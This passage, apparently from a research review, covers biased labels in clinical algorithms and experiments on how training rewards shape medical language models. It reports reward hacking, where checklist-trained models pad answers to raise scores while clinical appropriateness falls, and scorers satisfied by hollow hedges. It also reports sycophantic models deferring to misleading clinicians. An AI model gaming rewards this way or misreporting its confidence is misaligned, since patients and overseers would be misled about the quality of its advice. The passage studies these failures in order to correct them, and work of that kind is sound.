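New York's financial and health departments reacted within days. Becker's Hospital Review's *New York investigates UnitedHealth algorithm after racial bias claims* reports that they wrote to the chief executive of UnitedHealth Group, whose data and services business, Optum, produced the score, on 25 October 2019. They asked the company to prove that the score was not racially biased or stop using it, noting that state law forbids insurers to rely on a discriminatory algorithm. The letter objected specifically to using past spending to judge patients' present needs, according to Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm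 for racial bias*. UnitedHealth defended the product, the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019) reported.

### A doctor's diagnosis in place of the disease

The number of chronic conditions a patient has is a better measure of illness than spending, but hospitals count only diagnosed conditions. Someone who rarely sees a doctor can have diabetes for years without a diagnosis. If Black patients go undiagnosed more often, the audit understated the gap in illness, and a model retrained on diagnoses would keep part of the original error.

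Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023), in *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, show this effect for diabetes. They used 2011 to 2018 data on about 18,000 adults aged 18 to 70 from a national American health survey, which asks people whether a doctor has ever told them they have diabetes and also tests their blood. They trained a model to predict a doctor's diagnosis from age, body mass index (weight relative to height), and race or ethnicity. They then compared its predictions with a fuller label that counted people as diabetic if either the blood test or a doctor had found the disease.

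The model underestimated risk in every group, but most severely for Black, Asian and Hispanic people. It had information on race and ethnicity, so a missing predictor was not the cause. It had accurately learned who gets diagnosed. The paper suggests that unequal access to care is part of the reason, and cites evidence that Black patients see primary care doctors less often than White patients with similar health. Its data do not separate this from other explanations, such as differences in whom doctors test.

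The researchers could detect the error because the survey tested people whether or not they had symptoms, whereas a hospital's records contain blood tests mainly for people someone chose to test. For such cases, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest measuring the goal in a smaller group if measuring it for everyone would cost too much. That group may be large enough to check a model even if it is too small to train one. They also cite several studies, including a 2021 study of knee pain, in which training on the outcome itself instead of a proxy reduced racial inequalities and improved accuracy.

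### Attendance and length of stay

Missed appointments and days in hospital come from the same administrative records as cost and, like cost, depend on patients' circumstances. A patient may miss an appointment because she feels better or because the bus did not come. *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* (Chen, Pierson and colleagues, 2021) describes a large study of laboratory tests in which information about the process of care predicted three-year survival better than patients' physiology did. Models can therefore learn a lot from how the health system has treated a patient.

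Attendance, unlike cost, is often the very thing a clinic wants to predict, so the label may be correct and the prediction fair by any test of accuracy. The harm can come from how the clinic uses the prediction. As an invented example, suppose a clinic double-books patients who are likely to miss their appointments. Carol misses 40% of hers because her bus is unreliable, and the clinic books her into the same slot as another patient who also misses 40%. Whenever Carol arrives, there is a 60% chance that the other patient has arrived too. Her neighbour, who drives and misses 5%, has his slot to himself. Double-booking reduces the clinic's idle time, but most of the waiting falls to the patients with the worst transport.

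The clinic could use the same prediction to offer Carol a lift, but aiming only to maximise attendance can distort that decision too. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues simulated a similar problem, a transport scheme for people with court dates. Their fictional city had 5,000 White and 5,000 Black residents due in court, a budget of $10,000, and transport costs of $5 a mile. As in Boston, the Black residents lived further from the courthouse on average. Spending the money to get as many people as possible to court produced 730 extra appearances, with about 30% of the rides going to Black residents. Dividing the rides equally between the two groups produced 710, or 20 fewer. When the researchers put a similar trade-off to 144 Americans, only 19% preferred the option that maximised attendance.

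Length of stay creates a similar problem when a hospital wants to free beds. Suppose it sends case managers, who arrange care after discharge, to patients whom a model expects to go home soon. A man who lives alone on the fourth floor may be medically ready to leave on Tuesday but stay until Friday because nobody has arranged help at home. The lengths of stay in the training data are accurate, but for patients like him they include the delay that the hospital wants to remove. The model therefore predicts a long stay, and the hospital sends the case manager to someone else, even though she could have shortened the man's stay by three days.

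Official hospital ratings have the same problem. Obermeyer and colleagues cite research showing that ratings based on deaths or readmissions penalise hospitals that serve poor or non-White populations.

### Better labels and missing counterfactuals

The man on the fourth floor also illustrates a deeper objection to relabelling. The hospital needs to know how long he would stay with a case manager and how long without one, but his record can contain only one of those stays. Tal, whose pneumonia example raised the same problem, calls it target specification bias and argues that better labels cannot remove it.

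He also gives the example of skin cancer, where developers often label images of lesions with biopsy results, which are highly reliable. But Black patients in the United States typically receive their diagnosis at a later stage, so the records may contain too few of their early cancers. A doctor deciding whom to refer wants to know what a timely biopsy would find. Even a model that reproduced every biopsy result perfectly would have learned from many biopsies that were done late.

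The objection also applies to the care-management score. Obermeyer and colleagues state that choosing the patients who would benefit most is a question of cause and effect. Health systems avoid it by assuming that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most. Changing the label from cost to illness leaves that assumption in place. Extra appointments may no longer help a patient with six advanced conditions, but could prevent a stroke in a patient with two.

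Tal is right that no choice of label removes this problem, but that is a poor reason to keep a bad label. Using cost as the label added a separate error, and changing the label removed most of that error, by one measure, in the manufacturer's test. Answering the remaining question needs a different kind of evidence, such as a trial that offers programme places to some eligible patients at random and compares their results with those of the other eligible patients.

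### Removing predictors

Hospitals that buy a finished score or have only billing data may be unable to change the label, but they may still be able to change the predictors. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues used fewer predictors in the reanalysis described earlier. Their smaller model found more of the sickest patients and enrolled more Black patients because the fuller model had favoured patients who were likely to be expensive, and those patients were disproportionately White.

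The reanalysis dropped 22 predictors at once, including race, so it cannot show how much each one mattered. Developers also cannot assume that a shorter list of predictors is always better. In a second case study, the same team used records of 25,918 felony arrests in a large American county to predict new arrests, as a proxy for new crimes. Real offending is unobservable, so they simulated it under a range of assumptions. Leaving out whether an arrest took place in a heavily policed area improved predictions of offending under some assumptions and worsened them under others. The team could not determine from the records alone which assumption was true. In health care, developers would similarly need to know how a predictor relates to illness as well as to spending.

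These results do not show that race should be removed from medical models generally. In *Patient-centered appraisal of race-free clinical risk assessment*, Manski (2022) argues that removing it would harm patients of all races. His argument is mathematical and uses no new data. A doctor with accurate risk estimates for finely divided groups of patients can always ignore the finer divisions and make the same decisions as a colleague who lacks them. She can make better decisions wherever the best treatment differs between the finer groups. On this view, race belongs in a model whenever it helps to predict the disease, whether the reason is biological or social.

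Chohlas-Wood and colleagues quantify the harm, again using diabetes. They assume that screening is worthwhile for people whose risk is above 1.5%. A model that omits race and ethnicity estimates the risk for a 30-year-old Asian patient with a BMI of 21.5 at about 1.15%, which is too low for screening. Among Asian patients with that score, the actual rate of diabetes is close to 2%. If screening followed this model, nearly 14% of Asian patients who could expect to benefit from it would miss out, and about 9% of White patients would have tests that they would be better off without.

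The two sets of results are compatible because the models are trained on different labels. The diabetes model predicts disease, using blood tests as well as diagnoses, so including race helps identify people who are ill. A cost model can use race to predict who will receive less care, and then rank those people lower. Manski assumes accurate predictions of illness, which a cost label does not provide. He also assumes that each group can have whatever care suits it best, whereas a care-management programme has a limited number of places.

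Manski quotes a guide by Obermeyer and others that advises developers to focus on what a model predicts, not on which variables it uses. This advice is sound when developers can choose the label, but the reanalysis shows that the choice of variables also matters when they must use a biased label.

Chohlas-Wood and colleagues accept that using race in medicine, even if it improves accuracy, could encourage the belief that racial groups differ by nature and deepen many patients' existing distrust. Manski knows of no research on how many Americans object to the practice, or on whether they would still object if it greatly improved health. A hospital that stops using race for these reasons should at least calculate how many patients will miss a useful test as a result.

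### How developers still arrive at the wrong label

*Burying the Lead* (Kernahan, Bartels and colleagues, 2025) examined why developers choose unsuitable labels. The reviewers searched for articles published between January 2023 and June 2024 about models that use the free text of medical records to support clinical decisions, and found ten that met their criteria. For each article, they worked out from the stated clinical goal what the model should predict, and compared that with the label the developers had used. The sample is small and covers published designs rather than tools in use, and the reviewers had to rely on what each article disclosed.

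When the label did not fit the goal, the cause was usually the data the developers could get. In the cases the reviewers examined closely, the developers knew about the mismatch but continued, justifying the work by another goal the model could still serve. Vague descriptions then made the mismatch hard to see. For instance, a hospital manager who reads that a model "predicts diabetes" cannot tell from this whether it predicts the disease or a doctor's record of it.

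## Experiments on language models rewarded or chosen for confident answers

People who train language models also have to use the labels they can get, usually people's ratings of answers or an answer key. Neither records whether a model was right to sound as sure as it did. One explanation for overconfident medical chatbots is that raters prefer confident answers, training on those ratings rewards confidence, benchmarks give no credit for answering "I don't know", and hospitals then choose the tools that sound most decisive. Experiments are relevant to every step except the hospitals' choice, which is an inference. Many of these experiments come from outside medicine.

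### Raters and reward models

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) studied raters and preference training in models from 2023 and earlier, so their results are now mainly of historical interest. They searched four public datasets that record which of two answers a rater preferred, looking for hedges, such as "I think it's", and emphatic phrases, such as "I'm certain it's". Raters marked down hedges, which appeared in 5.02% of rejected answers and 4.47% of preferred ones. They did not reward emphatic phrases, which were also slightly more common in rejected answers (2.95% against 2.72%) and did a little worse than plain statements.

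The gap is small, and the hedged answers may simply have been worse, since writers hedge when they are less sure. A second test avoids this problem by varying only the wording. Zhou and colleagues had a public reward model trained on these datasets score stock phrases as replies to questions about capital cities. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, emphatic phrases 0.82 and hedges −1.86. A chatbot trained with this reward model would learn to drop its hedges, including the justified ones.

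The team also compared models at different stages of training. In the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families, base models, which had only learned to predict text, hedged more often than they used emphatic phrases. After preference training, the pattern reversed. One GPT-3 version trained to follow instructions, but without preference training, still hedged more, which suggests that preference training caused the change. This comparison counted phrases and did not measure calibration. In a separate test that bears more directly on calibration, the researchers asked nine models to express their certainty on multiple-choice questions. The models were right in 53% of their emphatic answers and 32% of their hedged ones, so almost half of the emphatic answers were wrong.

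### Rewards from an answer key

Developers of reasoning models often use no raters and instead give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, measured how this affects calibration. They trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 20,000 questions that required it to combine facts from several paragraphs. They had removed some or all of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the information it needed. They then asked it to state its confidence in each answer on this task and on six others covering trivia, science, common sense and mathematics.

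The table gives the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy. Zero is a perfect match.

| Training | Accuracy, training task | Calibration error, training task | Accuracy, other tasks | Calibration error, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
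| Reward that also scores confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On the training task, the ordinary reward reduced the calibration error only because accuracy rose closer to the model's already excessive confidence. An error of 0.37 with 63% accuracy is what one would expect from a model that reports nearly 100% confidence in every answer. On the other tasks, accuracy barely changed and calibration got worse. The model's stated confidence was also no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

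This is good evidence that a right-or-wrong reward can damage calibration outside the task it was meant for. It is weaker evidence about medical chatbots, because none of the tasks was medical and the model was far smaller than commercial ones. The base model was also badly overconfident before any reward, so the reward cannot be the only cause of its overconfidence. However, Damani and colleagues cite earlier studies in which well-calibrated models became overconfident after reinforcement learning.

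### Medical questions with no right option

Most exam questions have a right option, so a high score is little evidence that a model can recognise when it does not know the answer. Griot, Hemptinne and colleagues (2025) tested this ability in *Large Language Models lack essential metacognition for reliable medical reasoning*, using MetaMedQA, a set of medical questions where the right response is sometimes to admit ignorance. They found that models with expert-level exam results struggled to recognise the limits of their knowledge, adjust their confidence, and notice when a question did not contain enough information to answer it.

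*Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* (2026) reuses the same question set to test two OpenAI models, the small GPT-4.1 nano and the much stronger GPT-5.5. Each model answered 1,373 questions and stated its confidence. GPT-4.1 nano was right 56.4% of the time with an average confidence of 79.7%, a gap of 23 percentage points. GPT-5.5 was right 84.9% of the time with an average confidence of 91.2%, a gap of 6 points. GPT-5.5 also recognised 67.8% of the questions from which the correct option was missing, compared with 19.1% for GPT-4.1 nano, and 56.2% of those that could not be answered at all, compared with 25.9%.

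On this evidence, the problem persists in 2026 in a milder form. GPT-5.5 failed to recognise about 44% of the unanswerable questions, and its wrong answers still came with high stated confidence, even though its calibration error of 0.062 would look reassuring in a product comparison. The two models differ in size as well as age, so it is unclear from this comparison whether better training or greater capability brought the improvement.

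One experiment in *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* compared people with several chatbots. Both answered factual questions from unpublished datasets and rated their confidence before and after. People were overconfident both times, as was every chatbot except Claude Sonnet, which was underconfident beforehand and overconfident afterwards. All the chatbots except ChatGPT judged their overall performance more accurately than people judged theirs, but both people and chatbots were close to chance at telling which of their own answers were right. Since people were overconfident too, overconfidence can arise without a reward model, although a reward can make it worse.

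It is less clear how much this affects what hospitals buy. A hospital that compares products by exam accuracy will favour models that guess, for the arithmetical reason given earlier. Hospitals may also favour tools because they sound decisive, but that is speculation. McLeod Health's physicians chose their scribe for other reasons, so a tool's tone may matter less than this explanation implies.

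### The decline of the disclaimer

Early chatbots often said they were not doctors when people asked them medical questions. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, measured how this changed. They sent 500 common patient questions and 1,500 medical images to models released between 2022 and 2025, three times each, and looked for statements that the model was an AI or was not qualified to give medical advice. For the written questions, the share of answers with such a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for the 2022 model to 12.4% for the 2023 models, 7.5% for the 2024 models and 0.97% for the 2025 models.

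The 2022 figure comes from one model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the later years cover a changing mix of companies. But OpenAI's models show the same decline, from 26.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 16.5% for GPT-4 and none for GPT-4.5. The result for images is less certain. Sharma and colleagues report a fall from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025, but one of their four 2025 models, Gemini 2.0 Flash, still added a disclaimer to 68.8% of its chest X-ray answers and more than a quarter of its answers about mammograms and skin. The average of the rates they give for the four models is about 10%.

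The researchers could not identify the cause because companies do not publish how they design these safeguards. Models that read the images more accurately gave fewer disclaimers. This may be because raters disliked the warnings, or because developers thought a better product needed fewer of them.

Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026), in *Curbside Chatbots*, provide a more recent count of disclaimers. They wrote 19 mental health cases in three versions, as if from a clinician, a relative or the patient, and collected 35,055 answers from 41 models. Overall, 11% of the answers contained a disclaimer, and 21 of the models included one in less than 2% of their answers. The table shows some of the results for the patient's version.

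| Model | Said it was not a doctor or not qualified | Advised seeing a professional |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 12% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1% | 93% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2% | 95% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3% | 96% |
| Grok 4.3 | 56% | 98% |
| Grok 4.6 | 40% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 91% | 99% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 4% | 100% |

Flathers and colleagues see no clear pattern across developers or generations, although some companies' newer models give fewer disclaimers than their older ones. Anthropic's rates were low throughout. Advice to see a professional, which Sharma and colleagues deliberately left out of their count, is nearly universal when a patient or relative asks. A language model counted such advice in 85% of all answers. Human coders, who often disagreed with one another on this point, found it in 74% of a validation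 sample. Most current models have therefore stopped describing their own limits but still refer people to a doctor.

A disclaimer does not tell a patient how likely a particular answer is to be wrong. If a chatbot attaches the same advice to every answer, the advice cannot help her tell a sound answer from a bad one. The decline in disclaimers therefore does not show that calibration has declined, although disclaimers are an attractive measure of caution because they are easy to count. GPT-5.5 had much better calibration than GPT-4.1 nano on the MetaMedQA questions, but it almost never gave a disclaimer in the mental health cases.

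### How readers respond to doubt

Zhou and colleagues ran a trivia game in which an imaginary AI agent called Marvin answered questions about obscure capital cities. In one version, 25 players saw only the opening words of each reply and decided whether to rely on Marvin or look the answer up. They relied on Marvin about 90% of the time when the reply expressed certainty, and nearly 90% of the time when it was a plain statement. When the reply hedged, they looked the answer up about 90% of the time. The players never saw the answers, so accuracy could not have influenced their choices. They took the absence of hedging as a sign of certainty, so a chatbot can mislead people just by failing to express uncertainty.

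Other groups of 25 played 50 rounds with full answers and feedback. Players earned a point for relying on a right answer, lost a point for relying on a wrong one, and scored nothing for looking the answer up. When Marvin hedged only on his wrong answers, players made the right decision 97% of the time. Another group saw five confident wrong answers among the first 20 questions. They made the right decision 76% of the time during those questions and only 86% in the remaining rounds, even though Marvin's wording was reliable again.

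The participants were small groups of Americans answering trivia questions with only points at stake, and the researchers excluded the lowest-scoring fifth to remove people who weren't trying. A frightened patient or an experienced doctor might respond differently. Still, the experiment shows that well-placed hedges can be very useful to readers, and that a few confident errors can reduce the hedges' usefulness for some time.

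### When the clinician supplies the confidence

A doctor may tell a language model what she suspects before asking for its opinion. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) simulated this in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, using 61 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They tested eight models in 21 settings, which differed mainly in how much reasoning the model did before it answered. Each model saw a case alone, then with notes from an expert whose list of possible diagnoses included the right one, and separately with notes from a clinician whose list left it out. The researchers instructed the models to do their own analysis.

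With the expert's notes, the right diagnosis appeared in the model's list more often in all 21 settings, by an average of 20.4 percentage points. Some of that gain must be copying, because the notes contained the right diagnosis. With the misleading notes, it appeared 5.4 points less often on average, and the fall was statistically significant in 14 settings. The fall was 29.8 points for GPT-4o, an older model, and almost zero for Gemini 3 Pro. The misleading notes also proposed harmful next steps, which clinicians had graded by severity. Over 20 runs of each case, the models repeated at least once an average of 32.1% of the steps that could have led to a death.

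Lopez and colleagues then told GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash that the clinician was unsure, by adding a sentence that began "I am not confident in my reasoning". Misleading notes had cut GPT-5's rate of listing the right diagnosis from 75.5% to 65.1%, and the added sentence eliminated that drop. Claude's rate had fallen from 70.5% to 67.3%, and the sentence raised it to 73.0%. The expert's notes still improved results in all three models.

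With misleading notes, the remedy did little or nothing to move the right diagnosis to the top of the list for GPT-5 and Gemini. Neither it nor the two related prompts the team tried reliably stopped GPT-5 from repeating the most dangerous suggestions. The remedy also depends on clinicians knowing when they are unsure, because a doctor who is confidently wrong will not add the sentence. The study used scripts in place of real clinicians, so it did not show how often they would add it.

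A hospital that chose a model for its resistance to persuasion would also get one that rejected more valid corrections. Lopez and colleagues argued with models after the models had picked a diagnosis. GPT-5 without extra reasoning accepted a correct argument 86.4% of the time when its diagnosis was wrong, but it also gave up a right diagnosis for a plausible wrong one 45.7% of the time. At its higher reasoning settings, it gave up a right diagnosis only about 6% or 7% of the time, but accepted a correction only about 27% of the time. Lopez and colleagues attribute the readiness to agree to training methods designed for consumer products. This is plausible given the evidence on raters, but their experiments did not vary the training.

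### Rewards that score stated confidence

The bottom row of the earlier table shows the remedy that Damani and colleagues tested. The model states a confidence *q* between 0 and 1 with each answer, and receives

reward = *c* − (*q* − *c*)²,

where *c* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of how good a probability forecast was.

Suppose a model's best answer has a 0.3 chance of being right. The ordinary reward averages 0.3 whatever confidence the model states. If the model states complete certainty, the new reward is 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, an average of −0.4. If it states a confidence of 0.3, the average is 0.09, the highest possible for that answer. In general, the highest average reward for an answer with a chance *p* of being right is *p*², reached only when the stated confidence equals *p*. Because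 *p*² rises with *p*, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

Damani and colleagues point out that the logarithmic score, another standard way to reward accurate probabilities, can reward a wrong answer more than a right one. If it replaces the squared term, an answer with an even chance of being right receives about −0.19 on average at best, while an answer that is certain to be wrong, given with zero confidence, receives 0. A developer who picked the more familiar logarithmic score could end up training a model to give useless answers and report no confidence in them.

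In the experiment, the Brier version reduced accuracy on the training task by less than one percentage point and almost eliminated the calibration error. In a second experiment, on mathematics problems, it reduced the error from 0.26 to 0.10. On unfamiliar tasks its error was still large, at 0.21. A separate model trained only to judge the first one's answers did nearly as well, with errors of 0.07 on the training task and 0.24 on unfamiliar tasks, but this method requires running two large models. For mathematics, a version with extra preparatory training had the best calibration but lost accuracy on other subjects.

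The method needs an answer key, which a developer has for exam questions but often not for advice to a patient with vague symptoms. It also never makes abstaining the better choice, because *p*² cannot fall below zero. The model therefore always answers, and the reader must decide what to do with a confidence of 0.3. The penalty for errors that Kalai and colleagues propose makes abstaining the better choice below a set confidence threshold. A penalty seems the better fit for drug doses, where a hospital can specify how confident the model must be to answer. Stated confidence suits questions where readers differ in how much risk they can accept, provided that they see the number and understand it.

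### Hedges that satisfy a scorer

Training can also add hedges, and an added hedge may do no good. In *Neurosymbolic Alignment for Physiologically-Safe Clinical Language Models*, Abdullah, Cambria and Živković (2026) rewarded a small medical model for safety. Their scorer checked each answer against a large database of links between drugs, diseases and the body's normal limits, and they trained the model to prefer answers with higher scores. On invented clinical scenarios, the scorer rated 90.8% of the model's answers safe, against 69.5% for a model with ordinary preference training.

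The paper acknowledges the risk that a model could raise this score without becoming safer. The model could add a condition that satisfies the scorer but keep the original recommendation, replace a drug's name with the name of its class, or defer to a doctor in general terms. The paper does not count how often these shortcuts occurred.

An invented example shows how the first would work. A chatbot recommends ibuprofen to a woman with failing kidneys, and the scorer penalises the answer. After more training, the chatbot writes that ibuprofen can help "provided that kidney function is adequate". The sentence is now correct, but a woman who does not know her kidney function will still take the ibuprofen.

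Because the same scorer was used to train the model and to measure the main result, the team added independent checks. A rule-based drug checker passed 86.4% of the answers, up from 65.2%. In samples of 100 answers per model, physicians who did not know which model had written each answer found physiologically impossible statements in 5.1%, down from 14.1%. These results make it unlikely that the improvement was entirely superficial. The checks might still miss the ibuprofen sentence, since nothing in it is physiologically impossible.

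Other conditional hedges are what a good doctor would write. Flathers and colleagues found 541 answers that mentioned a benzodiazepine, a type of sedative, for generalised anxiety. All but two included a warning about dependence, a time limit or a statement that the drug was not a first choice. The models had rated these drugs slightly below zero as initial treatments, on a scale from −3 to +3, so the conditions matched the ratings. A scorer that counted conditional phrases would give these warnings the same credit as the one about ibuprofen. To tell them apart, someone has to judge whether the condition would change what the reader does.

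### The harm of too much caution

Unwarranted doubt also misleads people. In another version of the trivia game, Marvin hedged on five answers that were right. Players made the right decision only 66% of the time in that stage, compared with 76% for those who had met confident errors. They recovered fully once his wording became reliable, and were then right 98% of the time, compared with 86% in the other group. In this small experiment, needless hedging did more damage at first, but the damage from confident errors lasted longer. The game counted a missed point and a lost point as equally bad. In medicine the balance would depend on the case, because an unnecessary appointment usually does less harm than a missed heart attack, while a patient who is wrongly talked out of a treatment can be seriously harmed.

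Flathers and colleagues have evidence that language models give patients less information than they give doctors. Lisdexamfetamine is the only drug that the US regulator has approved for binge-eating disorder. When asked simply what they would recommend, the models mentioned the drug in 92% of answers to clinicians, 36% to relatives and 18% to patients. The figure for patients was 79% when they asked specifically about medication. The models could evidently produce the information but usually left it out of answers to patients who didn't ask about medication.

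Part of that gap may be justified. The clinician's version named the diagnosis, while the patient's version described symptoms in casual language. A drug recommendation should be more tentative when the diagnosis is uncertain, and a patient who follows the advice to see a professional may hear about the drug from them. The result shows that caution can remove useful facts from an answer, but it does not show that anyone's health suffered.

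Abdullah and colleagues warn that penalising unsafe advice heavily may teach a model to abstain too often, while penalising abstention heavily may teach it to give specific answers without good grounds. Their benchmark did not count abstentions as safe, and the models abstained in fewer than 0.3% of answers. Sharma and colleagues want a disclaimer in every medical answer, adapted to the seriousness of the case. The adaptation is the valuable part, because Marvin's players made good decisions when his hedges marked the answers that were wrong, and a warning on every answer would not have helped them decide which ones to check.

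## Experiments on language models rewarded for checklist coverage and user approval

When a medical question has no answer key, developers often score the reply against a checklist. The best-known medical example is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. According to *Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical tests that includes it, HealthBench has 5,000 conversations between a language model and a patient or clinician, most of them written by software. For each conversation, physicians wrote criteria covering qualities such as accuracy, completeness and communication. In total, 262 physicians from 60 countries wrote 48,562 criteria. A subset of 3,671 conversations uses 34 shared criteria that several physicians validated, for critical behaviour such as sending someone to emergency care.

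A second language model, called the judge, marks which criteria an answer meets. Developers can use the resulting score to compare finished models, or use a similar checklist to calculate a reward during training.

### How a checklist becomes a reward

In reinforcement learning on a checklist, the model writes several answers to a question, and the judge's marks determine the reward for each. The usual formula is

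R = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₘsₘ) ÷ W.

Here wᵢ is the weight of criterion i, and sᵢ is 1 if the judge finds that the criterion applies to the answer and 0 if not. Criteria for things to avoid have negative weights. W is the sum of the positive weights. The formula raises any result below 0 to 0 and lowers any result above 1 to 1.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives an example from its training data. A patient has neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, and the checklist has 32 criteria worth 233 points. Listing urgent warning signs earns 10 points. Stating that the pain followed a car accident, which the patient has just said, earns 8, and describing whiplash as a common injury earns 7. An answer that does only the last two therefore scores higher than one that only lists the warning signs.

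### Higher coverage and worse answers

In that paper, researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model with 4 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), using medical checklists from RubricHub, a public collection generated by software. They then tested the model on HealthBench. Coverage was its score on the criteria written for each conversation, which resemble the training checklists. Appropriateness was its score on the shared physician criteria, which the researchers kept out of training.

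Averaged over three training runs, coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1 out of 100, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Answers grew from about 3,000 characters to 11,700. In a version with 8 billion parameters, appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5. Published work usually reports only coverage, so a developer following that practice would have recorded an improvement.

One HealthBench user writes only "My baby has a fever." The trained model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the shared criteria that applied. To meet the first, a reply must give an emergency referral without being so wordy or indirect that it distracts the user from seeking care. To meet the second, it must find out the missing facts or give advice for each likely situation. In another conversation, the advice to call 911 first appeared after 2,165 characters, or roughly 350 words.

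### A test of the reward before training

The researchers could see this incentive in the reward before they trained anything. They took the original model's answers to 300 clinical cases, made one type of edit at a time, and measured the change in reward on a 100-point scale. Naming an item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Recommending a needless high-risk test changed it by only 0.3, because there was no criterion against it. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by 0.9, about as much as rewording an answer changed it.

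A model can therefore score about six points higher by leaving out the decision and adding a medical term. Small models can also name medical terms easily, but often get the clinical reasoning behind a correct decision wrong. This test alone would not prove that training leads a model to exploit the incentive, but the trained model's long, unfocused answers are what we would expect if it did. A developer can easily run the test before choosing a reward.

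### Length, judge and data

Length was an obvious possible cause, so the researchers halved the maximum length. This made answers 42% shorter, but appropriateness rose only to 27.1. The answers were still more than twice as long as the original model's, so this test does not completely rule out length. However, a model trained with the remedy described below wrote longer answers than these and scored almost ten points higher.

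The choice of judge did not explain the damage either, although it affected the measured size. Appropriateness fell by 28.1 points when scored by DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which scored the main results and had no part in the training reward, but by only 8.2 points when scored by a judge from the same family as the training judge. A developer who checked the model with a relative of its training judge would therefore miss most of the problem. When two judges compared whole answers without a checklist, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the original model in 65.7% of pairs and GPT-5.6-luna did so in 93.6%, excluding ties and inconsistent verdicts.

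To test the data, the researchers trained the same model to imitate sample answers from RubricHub, each the best of six by checklist score. Appropriateness rose to 66.3, and coverage reached about 35. Choosing answers by checklist did no visible harm to appropriateness, whereas reinforcement learning on checklists from the same collection halved it. This fits the earlier argument that searching a huge range of behaviour is riskier than choosing from a short list, though another possible explanation is that the sample answers came from a stronger model. Imitation did lower the model's score on a medical exam benchmark by 5.7 points.

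Tripling the weight of critical criteria and giving none to formatting or duplicates left appropriateness at 25.3. A penalty for moving away from the original model restored it to 49.3, but only when it was strong enough to prevent most of the learning.

These results are good evidence that this reward damaged these models. The same kind of reward improved models trained on writing tasks by 16 points on a separate test of appropriateness, so the harm depends on the task and the checklist. The experiments do not show that any company trained a medical product this way. Commercial models are much larger, and for them making the right decision may be easier than padding an answer.

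### Grouping criteria that must all hold

The paper attributes this to scoring each criterion separately and adding up the points, which lets an answer make up for missing a critical criterion by meeting easy ones. Its proposed remedy, ProRubric, uses a language model to sort each checklist's criteria into two to five groups before training. An answer earns a group's points only if it meets every criterion in that group.

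For the car accident, the four groups cover recognising an emergency (59 points), explaining possible causes (118), describing the expected examination and tests (36), and communicating clearly (20). Each group also has a failure clause. For example, an answer fails the emergency group if it does not recommend urgent medical evaluation, whatever else it contains. An answer with that omission now loses 59 of the 233 points, about a quarter of the reward.

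Grouping also changes how much the model gains by meeting one more criterion. If it has a 0.1 chance of meeting all the others in the group, meeting the last one earns a tenth of the group's points on average, compared with nine tenths if the chance is 0.9. This assumes that criteria are met independently, which is often untrue in practice, but it shows why isolated facts lose most of their value.

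| Training reward | Coverage | Appropriateness | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 26.6 | 54.1 | 3,000 |
| Separate points, added up | 32.1 | 26.0 | 11,700 |
| Same criteria, grouped word for word | 33.8 | 34.9 | 10,400 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 34.9 | 36.7 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 | 9,800 |

The middle three rows use identical criteria, so the gain of 9 to 11 points comes from how the judge applied them. Asking the judge to read the whole checklist and give one overall score did as well as ProRubric in medicine, and didn't require sorting or rewriting anything. The evidence against rewarding each criterion separately is therefore stronger than the evidence for ProRubric's particular groups.

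None of these rewards restored appropriateness to the original model's 54.1. ProRubric recovered a little under two fifths of the loss. It still adds up points across groups, so extra material can raise the score, and the model trained with it wrote answers three times as long as the original model's. In the test on edited answers, deleting the key recommendation lowered the score by only 2.2 points even under ProRubric. Combining ProRubric with a moderate penalty for moving away from the original model gave a better balance, with appropriateness of 48.0 and coverage of 30.5.

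No clinician scored the trained models' answers, but the researchers checked DeepSeek-V4-Pro against physicians' existing judgements of 29,511 pairs of answers and criteria. On a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.62 and the average physician scored 0.65. The gap was wider for criteria about the right level of detail in complex responses, where DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 0.45 and the average physician 0.57. It is also unclear whether ProRubric is better than no checklist training, because the two judges disagreed when they compared whole answers without a checklist. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the original model in 33% of decided pairs, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred it in 80%.

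### Missing criteria as a rival explanation

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues had already reported a similar reversal, and explained it differently, in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They also used RubricHub checklists, training a 7-billion-parameter model with either a weak or a strong judge, and then compared each judge's marks with those of three leading models.

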